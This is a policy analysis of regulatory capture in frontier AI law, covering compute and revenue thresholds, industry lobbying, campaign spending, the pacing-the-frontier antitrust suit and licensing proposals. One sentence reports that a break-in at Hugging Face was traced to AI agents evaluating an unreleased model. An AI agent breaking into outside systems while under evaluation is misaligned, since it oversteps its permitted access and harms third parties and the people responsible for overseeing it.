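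Few successful AI developers would hold back their sales for this reason. A company that doubles its revenue every year grows from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks.

Compute is easier to adjust, because the developer chooses it before training starts. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to about −0.05. Cutting a run from 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 0.99 × 10²⁶ would therefore raise the error by about 0.5 percent, a small loss for saving $10 million a year. Cutting it to 10²⁵ would raise the error by about 13 percent, which a frontier developer would be unlikely to accept. The theory predicts that developers close to a threshold will redesign their models to stay below it.

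Somebody also has to raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper. At $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. If that price halves every two years, the same run costs $35 million four years later, and a threshold meant for the largest firms covers much smaller ones. Some of those firms don't exist when legislators choose the number, so they cannot lobby for a different one. Public choice theory therefore predicts that legislators will leave the number alone until a well-organised group wants it changed, and then change it in the direction that group prefers.

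### Forty-nine employees

French labour law provides some of the best evidence on how companies behave near a threshold. A company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow a formal plan for larger layoffs. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found fewer than half as many with 50 employees as with 49. They estimated that the duties cost companies as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would. Small firms gained most, because companies that stopped hiring at 49 left more workers looking for jobs, which held wages down. Workers lost most, and large firms also lost some.

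French companies apparently undercounted their staff as well as limiting it to stay below 50 employees. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier, economists at the French statistics office, found in 2010 that the drop in the number of companies at 50 employees was much smaller in social security records than in tax returns. In 2019 France softened the threshold by delaying many duties until a company had stayed above it for five years. The same grace period would be useless for AI, since ChatGPT has existed for less than five years.

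Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an auditor must check an American company's internal financial controls if its shares held by outsiders are worth more than $75 million. Peter Iliev found in 2010 that this requirement nearly doubled audit fees for companies just over the threshold. According to Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, some companies below the threshold invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and announced more bad news, all of which kept their value down.

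The exemption for small companies began as a postponement, which regulators extended year after year until Congress made it permanent in 2010. In 2020 regulators widened it to many companies worth up to $700 million with revenue below $100 million. Each change favoured the companies that had complained, but may have served their shareholders less well. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated in 2017 that exempt companies had saved about $390 million in audit fees over eight years, while companies that did not fix undisclosed weaknesses lost about $720 million through worse performance.

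### The bank that outgrew its line

In 2010, after the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter supervision on banks with assets of $50 billion or more. Silicon Valley Bank was approaching that size in 2015, when its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate to raise the threshold and argued that banks like his posed no systemic risk. Many other regional banks also wanted a higher threshold. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, though it let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules from $100 billion. Adjusting the original threshold for inflation since 2010 would have raised it to about $58 billion.

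Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. The next month, in the central bank's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, blamed first the bank's managers and then supervisors who had been slow to see its problems and slower to make it fix them. He also concluded that the looser rules after 2018, and the less assertive supervision that came with them, had made matters worse. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, which would have forced it to act.

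Barr was judging a policy led by his predecessor, who disagreed with him. The old rules might not have saved the bank, because customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. The episode is better evidence about who moves thresholds than about how much harm the change did. A group of mid-sized companies close to the threshold asked for a higher one and got an increase far larger than inflation could explain. A bank could then quadruple in size without meeting the rules that Congress had once thought appropriate for it.

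### When nobody is exempt

Legislators might avoid the distortions that thresholds cause by applying the same rules to every company, as the European Union roughly did in 2018 with its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The law excuses companies with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, but not if they handle personal data regularly, which almost every online business does.

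*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, and a standard measure of concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Neither company needed to lobby for this, since a website that fears a fine has good reason to prefer a supplier with a large legal department.

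Most of the change faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The effect on small software makers looked more serious. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store left after GDPR took effect and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users. The fall in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which would have become popular.

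Exempting small firms shifts the burden of compliance to medium-sized ones. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, 2023) uses data on employees' jobs to estimate the share of each company's wage bill spent on complying with rules. The share averaged 1.34 percent. It rose with company size up to about 500 employees and then fell, as one would expect if exemptions protect the smallest companies and the largest can spread fixed costs over more sales.

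None of this proves that regulation has made American business less competitive overall. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok (2018), in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?*, counted restrictive words such as "must" and "shall" in federal rules and matched them to industries. Industries with more rules, or whose rules grew faster, had not lost more start-ups. Tabarrok is a well-known critic of regulation, so he had no obvious wish to find this. But in 2019 Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon reported that regulation held back small firms relative to large ones, especially in industries that lobbied heavily. Counting words treats a trivial duty the same as a ruinous one, so studies of single rules such as the GDPR are a better guide to what one AI law would do.

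### Where AI laws draw the line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever the size of the developer. At the chip price above, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, so duties costing $10 million a year could add about 70 percent to the cost of the smallest run covered. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explained that developers can rebut the presumption by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

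California's SB 53 applies to models starting at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Most of its duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Illinois has adopted the same two tests, and a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, includes them.

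The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) described an early version of New York's law that applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. That version also covered distilled models, smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. The change from spending to revenue helps a company with rich investors but few customers. A laboratory could spend $5 billion a year on research, sell $100 million of services, and escape the heaviest duties in all three states.

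Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would close that gap by applying rules to models above 10²⁵ FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

Crossing the American thresholds probably costs today's largest developers well under $10 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while those close to what companies already did had become law. In a report for AEI, Bailey defended compulsory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency is also cheap for a company that already employs people to write safety frameworks, whereas a newcomer has to hire them. Complying with Illinois's law will cost more because it requires yearly audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)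 noted that the law also requires monthly updates for employees who report problems and quarterly summaries for directors.

### Most Claude models fell below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, and that many of the models used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

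Under the three state laws, a Claude model below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is not a frontier model. Anthropic remains a frontier developer as long as it has "trained or initiated the training" of at least one larger model, a phrase the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes from the law. It would still need a safety framework, but only for its frontier models. California's requirements to publish a transparency report at release and to report serious incidents also concern frontier models, so the state might never learn of a dangerous incident with a smaller Claude model unless Anthropic chose to report it. If Anthropic had never crossed the threshold, it would have no duties as a frontier developer in these states, however large its revenue.

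When Anthropic makes a model by fine-tuning a larger one, the larger model's compute also counts toward the threshold, but it may not count when Anthropic trains a separate model to imitate the larger one. New York has dropped the clause that would have covered models trained this way.

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the states', so it probably covers many of the models that the state laws miss. It may not cover all of them, because "considerably less" than 10²⁶ could also mean less than 10²⁵. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which none of the state laws allow. The table applies each test to an imaginary model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, from a company with $10 billion in AI revenue and $5 billion in research spending.

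| Rule | Training compute | Company size | Does it cover the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | No test | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California, New York and Illinois | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above $500 million in revenue, for the heaviest duties | No |
| Proposal by Anthropic | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research | Yes |
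| Michigan's House Bill 4668, not enacted | No test | Above $100 million in yearly spending, and $5 million on one model | Yes |

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* described the Michigan bill's definition as one of several competing ones that would become harder to follow as more states added their own.

Better algorithms are a simpler explanation for McCandlish's figure, which is not evidence that Anthropic limited its training compute to avoid the law. A developer doing that would stop just short of 10²⁶, not far below it, and would be unlikely to propose a federal threshold of 10²⁵. The figure still points to a problem with the state laws, whose high threshold was meant to exempt small companies and now also exempts an efficient large one.

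David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is far too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his argument that it would burden small developers and benefit rich ones, and his estimate that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOPs. McCandlish's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, shows that this estimate is much too high for most Claude models. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) had quoted his claim that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

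That is the entry-barrier prediction, and whether it holds depends on the test for company size. If the bill keeps the dollar thresholds from Anthropic's June proposal, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would have no obligations, however much compute it used. Sacks has a better case about the distant future, when growth and inflation could push many ordinary software companies over the thresholds if Congress never updated them.

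### Who gets to move the line?

California's legislature changed its company test twice before SB 53 passed, each time exempting more companies, which fits the theory. An early California State Assembly analysis said a committee was adding a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. At the time, the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. A later Assembly analysis listed changes made "to address opposition concerns", which included raising the threshold to $500 million, dropping the independent audits, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust the definition.

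The analyses show that legislators expected exemptions to win support, but not that start-ups in particular stopped objecting, since the trade groups spoke for companies of many sizes. New York's amendments also narrowed the law by no longer covering distilled models, but they made the state laws match, which helps regulators as well as companies.

Losing the power to adjust the definition may be the most important of these changes. SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, so changing the threshold takes a new law. The European Commission can change its own threshold without one, and the AI Act requires it to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. LawAI, a legal think tank, warned California in 2025 that updating mechanisms tend to disappear from bills unless someone pushes for them, as had largely happened in SB 1047, the state's vetoed 2024 bill. Few do, because the people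 and companies that a later update would help don't yet know that they would benefit.

Predictions of how many models the fixed compute threshold will cover now look unreliable. The Center for Data Innovation cited projections by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Outsiders have tended to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models used, so the true numbers could be lower. A fixed threshold can also cover a weak model from a small company while missing a better one from a large company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one California still has to make as it implements the law.

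Outsiders can't yet test whether developers are redesigning models to stay below a compute threshold, because developers rarely publish exactly how much compute they used. A regulator that collected those figures confidentially could look for the French pattern of bunching just below the threshold. Many training runs between 0.9 and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and hardly any between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10²⁶ would be strong evidence of redesign, while a smooth spread across the threshold would count against the prediction.

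### Companies or capabilities?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes dropping the compute test and regulating large developers as companies. In its example, the law would apply to anyone who spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. A company with one covered model would also have to manage the risks of its other models, and risks that don't come from a particular model, such as a spy stealing a secret algorithm or an employee sabotaging the safety systems.

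A compute test leaves room for argument. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training and another 3 × 10²⁵ on generating artificial text to train on. The total is above 10²⁶ only if the compute used to generate text counts. Developers must also decide whether to count failed runs that they restart and training that continues after release. Companies can exploit each unclear case, and regulators have a reason to audit their records, so both spend money without making anyone safer.

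Research spending is harder to trim than a training run. The $10 million in the earlier example is 1 percent of spending at the $1 billion threshold, and a company that cut real research to stay under the threshold would fall behind its rivals. It might instead relabel some spending or split into several firms that each stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts can already treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. Tax law also discourages relabeling, because American companies claim tax credits for research and would have to report different figures to the tax office and the AI regulator.

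A company test can miss small, efficient developers. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that matched many leading American ones. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of even the EU's threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run at under $6 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded that if dangerous abilities spread to many such developers, regulating the largest companies would not be enough. LawAI preferred compute tests for now, combined with other measures, because officials can verify compute and it still gives some indication of risk.

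Legislators have found it hard to write a test of capability, which would seem to solve this problem because the ability to help build a weapon is what worries people. An early draft of SB 1047 covered models of "similar general capability" to those above its compute line. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) called that phrase largely unintelligible because the bill did not define it. Capability is also hard to measure. The UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that an AI agent's measured ability depends on how much computing power testers let it use, so a developer that wanted to stay below a capability line could run short tests.

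Ball and Ramakrishnan's deeper objection was that a developer would have reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them made the law apply. The Center for Data Innovation wanted CAISI to write a capability definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly. That would address outdated numerical thresholds, but it would also let the companies that know most about the tests help decide whether the law applies to them.

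Company characteristics are a safer basis for deciding who must test models for dangers, because a developer cannot escape that duty by testing less thoroughly. Regulators could then use the test results to decide what further duties a model needs. Low compute thresholds would still help find small developers that the company criteria miss, provided that crossing one required little more than a short report to the regulator.

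## Have AI companies asked for the rules that capture theory says they want?

If frontier developers wanted entry-barrier capture, they would ask for strict rules and resist exemptions for small rivals. Since 2023, most have instead opposed or tried to weaken binding rules whenever legislators were considering a specific bill, as corrosive capture predicts. Anthropic is the main exception, though only a partial one.

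### From asking for licences to opposing bills

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license powerful AI systems and withdraw the licence of any company that broke safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon backed licensing too, as Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* recounts. Google also favoured regulation, but it told the Commerce Department that existing agencies should do most of the regulating. Within a week of his testimony, Altman and two colleagues wrote that developers of less capable models should not need licences or audits.

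OpenAI was asking for less regulation in Europe. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had told EU officials in 2022 that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. The lobbying seems to have worked, because the draft AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat such systems as inherently high-risk and gave their developers a shorter list of duties.

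By May 2025 Altman had turned against American licences as well, telling another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Entry-barrier capture predicts that OpenAI would want licences more in 2025, when DeepSeek and others were undercutting it, than in 2023, when it was well ahead of its rivals. A likelier explanation for the change is that regulation seemed to be coming in 2023 whatever OpenAI did, so the company stood to gain by helping to write it. By 2025 the White House and the leaders of Congress didn't want new rules.

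A request for a federal override of state laws counts as weakening in the table, because the ten-year ban on state AI rules that Congress considered in 2025 would not have replaced them with federal ones.

| Proposal | Supported it, or stricter rules | Sought weaker rules or exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| American licences, 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft | OpenAI, for less capable models; Google, which preferred existing agencies |
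| EU AI Act, 2022–2023 | No prominent developer | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, France's Mistral |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic, mildly, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; Anthropic at first |
| Override of state AI laws, 2025 | Anthropic, which opposed the ten-year ban | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, Meta |
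| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI, once the governor had narrowed it | Andreessen Horowitz |

Anthropic's response to SB 1047 shows that it was only a partial exception. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to limit penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Legislators accepted much of this, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In a 2026 post archived by the newsletter The Code, Amodei said Anthropic had been "ambivalent" about the bill and had objected because the bill's size limit exempted too few small companies.

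Anthropic later asked for stricter rules. Until 2026, it focused on transparency laws and export controls for AI chips. In June 2026, Amodei called for compulsory tests and a government power to block or reverse dangerous releases. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, his proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

### Rival campaign funds

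Leading the Future, the first large super PAC for AI, started in August 2025. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) lists its main donors as OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The PAC wants one federal law to override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan 2026) describes the aim of the PAC's side as blocking state rules and punishing the legislators who promote them.

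A rival network, Public First, began a few months later and supports tighter regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit in the network. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, noted that Anthropic made it a condition that none of its money be spent on elections, though Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that he lost in June. Attacking one law's sponsor also warns other legislators, much as political spending by nuclear companies may have warned inspectors in Gordon and Hafer's model. However, a cryptocurrency investor told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he had donated to the other side because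 he feared a "ruthless political entity" silencing candidates.

Groups favouring regulation ended up spending more on the 2026 elections than Leading the Future and its allies, $44.4 million against $27.9 million by Gage's count of federal filings. This is surprising under Olson's theory, because the people AI might harm are numerous and disorganised. But much of the money came from a small group with a large stake, including Anthropic's staff and wealthy donors. Teachers' unions and technology workers also contributed.

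Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quoted Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, were unsure how much AI had affected the results, even though their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, favours regulation.

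Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put donations from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million and argued that such money drowns out ordinary voters. That may be right, but the total includes money from donors who want opposite laws, so it shows how much the industry cares about regulation but is weak evidence of which kind it wants.

### What researchers have found

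In early 2024 most experts on AI policy worried more about weak rules than about barriers to entry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews conducted that January and February with people in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Companies' use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three. Some European interviewees described attempts to weaken the AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute thresholds.

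Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI:

- Agenda-setting, such as steering debate towards some risks and away from others, came up in 15 interviews.
- Direct advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13.
- Influence over academics, for example through research funding, came up in 10.
- Control of information that officials lack came up in nine.

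Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

The counts measure what these experts noticed, which may differ from what works. The researchers found interviewees partly through referrals and contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the counts leave out people who had seen the lobbying from inside. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it.

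Two of the reasons interviewees gave for dismissing entry barriers are weaker now. One was that developers weren't seeking protection from competitors because they had yet to make AI a commercial success, but by August 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion. The other was that regulatory barriers hardly mattered beside billion-dollar training runs, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $140 million at the chip price assumed earlier.

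In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and evasion or disputed interpretations of existing law, and the justification given most often was that regulation stifles innovation. One example of the revolving door was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral.

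Birhane and colleagues define capture much more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. A company that breaks a privacy law has harmed the public, but it may not have influenced any regulator. Birhane and colleagues also said they were not measuring how much capture occurs. A count from news stories could not measure that, because journalists write about disputes more than about quiet compliance.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) offers little support for Wagner's theory that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material. It examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses wrote just over a quarter of the comments. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses.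 Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

This contest is much more even than the one over toxic air pollution, where companies contacted the agency far more often than public interest groups did. But those contacts took place before the agency proposed its rules, and most public comments come afterward. Citation counts also leave out companies' unpublished test results, which may be what officials most want to see. Tran and colleagues concluded only that comments alone are probably not how information capture happens, and noted that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

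### Bootleggers, Baptists and philanthropists

In the Reason article, Yandle applied his own theory to Altman's 2023 testimony. He argued that Altman's warnings about human extinction supplied the moral case, while a licensing scheme might let OpenAI help write standards for everyone else. Yandle allowed that Altman might be sincere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar argument about AI safety rules in general. It added that AI companies had a strong motive to seek state protection because they were in a price war, with quality-adjusted prices for AI models down about 80 percent since 2023. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson had warned in 2023 that licences would protect incumbents.

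David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has claimed that Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). The DMV, the office that issues American driving licences, is notorious for its queues. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it supports exempt them. The exemptions in SB 53 support his answer as far as start-ups are concerned.

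They are a weaker answer for large companies that publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy. Anthropic can withdraw a dangerous model because it runs its models on servers it controls. A developer that has published the weights cannot recall them, so a government power to reverse releases would threaten its whole way of doing business. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* called restrictions on open-source models a pillar of Amodei's plan. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights and address their particular risks. The bill's wording would show whether he got them, and I would look there first for entry-barrier capture.

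Some critics blame philanthropists. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long funded AI safety groups, and Curi noted its close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy's money had paid for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. The organization's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Its former co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

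These ties could give Anthropic the influence through shared outlook and friendship that Kwak described in banking. But Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk several years before Anthropic was founded, so the company's profits cannot have been the original motive. Groups funded by Open Philanthropy have also disagreed with Anthropic. One is the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic was asking legislators to weaken the bill. The charge would be stronger if such groups regularly dropped proposals once Anthropic objected.

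### Why motives cannot settle the argument

A company's call for regulation can be weak evidence that it is sincere, because a calculating company might make the same call. Suppose that half of all developers are sincere, and that 90 percent of sincere developers and 80 percent of calculating ones would call for regulation. Hearing a developer make that call should raise an observer's estimate of the chance that it is sincere from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If 60 percent of sincere developers but only 10 percent of calculating ones would support a rule that cost them more than it cost their rivals, support for that rule should raise the estimate from 50 percent to 86 percent.

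Anthropic's position has done it some harm. Curi reported that allies of President Trump had opened a new line of attack against the company and safety advocates, and such hostility can hurt a company when the government reviews models informally. But a reputation for caution may also attract customers and staff, so it is unclear whether the position has hurt Anthropic overall.

A company's staff may also disagree with its leaders, whereas in Olson's theory each firm is a single actor with one interest. Brockman withdrew a planned second $25 million for Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. AI researchers are scarce and can easily move to a rival, so their views may change what their employer lobbies for.

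Even a sincere supporter of regulation can back a law that happens to ruin competitors. The most useful evidence would be the amendments that companies request in private. Wei and colleagues cited reports that many companies were much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. Private requests from Anthropic to narrow exemptions for rivals would support Sacks's charge, while requests to soften its own duties would point to corrosive capture. Entry-barrier capture would look less likely if Anthropic fell behind, stood to gain from weaker rules, and still asked for strict rules on the leading models.

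### Was "pacing the frontier" a cartel?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to restrain competition, which would leave customers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

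Rival companies can gain from slowing down together. Suppose two developers will share $30 billion in revenue, and each can spend $10 billion on research to race or $4 billion to go slowly. If both race, each keeps $5 billion. If both go slowly, each keeps $11 billion. But if only one races, it takes $22 billion of the revenue and keeps $12 billion, while the other keeps $4 billion. So each races whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both went slowly.

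The same problem arises if the companies want to avoid a disaster rather than research costs. The lawsuit cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement could have come from members of a cartel or from people afraid of their own products.

Amodei's plan differs from a typical cartel in some ways. The executives agreed in public, whereas cartels usually hide their agreements. Amodei also said that Anthropic's preferred version would limit only the best models, not those of companies that were catching up. A cartel on those terms would soon lose customers to the companies outside it.

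Other features of the proposal fit capture theory better. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. In a companion newsletter, Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch, and that the outside monitoring he proposed would lack the penalties that make bank supervision work. Whatever its purpose, the plan would let the leading companies spend less on racing each other.

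Amodei also wanted the government to exempt safety talks between companies from antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request a ruse. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver, which suggests legal cover was not his main aim. The scope of any waiver would help show whether the request was about safety. Companies need to share test results and security failures to make their models safer, but they don't need to discuss prices or divide up customers.

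In November Anthropic slowed down on its own, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). In the example above, a company that slows alone loses money, so this is better evidence of sincerity than the September essay. The evidence is still modest, because six weeks is short and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

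The subscribers did not object to a company slowing down alone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) noted that they also did not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Stigler would have worried more about companies asking for regulation, because a private cartel struggles to punish members who cheat and cannot stop newcomers, while the Civil Aeronautics Board did both for the airlines for forty years. The cartel reading would gain support if the leading developers lobbied for a law that also slowed the companies behind them, and lose support if they accepted a law that slowed only themselves and their rivals then caught up.

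## Whom would a licence for frontier models favour?

Who gained from a licence for AI models would depend on when developers needed permission, who gave it and what that person could see.

### Permission to train, to release or to stay on sale

A government could require developers to get a licence before training a large model. Officials would have no model to test, so they would have to judge the developer's plans, security and record, which would give well-known developers a large advantage.

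A licence to release a model comes later, once testers can examine the model, but it does not cover what the developer does with the model before then. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that OpenAI traced a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to agents evaluating an unreleased model. The government could also order a developer to withdraw a model when evidence of danger appears, but this works only if the developer has kept the weights private.

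In June 2026, Amodei and his company, Anthropic, published a proposal that would let the government block or reverse the release of AI models above a compute threshold. He based it on the Federal Aviation Administration, since aircraft are also useful machines that can kill many people if badly designed. A qualified third party would first test the models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

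In the detailed version of the proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested something milder than aircraft certification, in which a developer would not need permission. It would have to publish its test results and regularly engage an independent evaluator, and an agency could act if:

- a required report or evaluation was missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
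- the developer or the evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. If the agency did nothing, the model would stay on sale, as new drugs did in the United States before 1962.

Anthropic also listed ways to prevent favouritism. The agency might have to ask a court for each penalty, with temporary orders in emergencies. It might have to rely on the four violations rather than its own opinion of the risk. It would hold equally capable models to the same standard, and a developer could appeal quickly.

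These limits would make it hard to punish a company for its politics, but they would leave the main judgement to the evaluator. If the evaluator missed a danger, the agency's own experts could not act on it. Anthropic acknowledged that developers might shop for a lenient evaluator, and suggested that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, much as Gujarat did with pollution auditors. But the proposal only suggests random assignment, while it would make hiring an evaluator compulsory. A legislature could easily require developers to hire evaluators without requiring random assignment, and public choice theory predicts that developers would prefer that.

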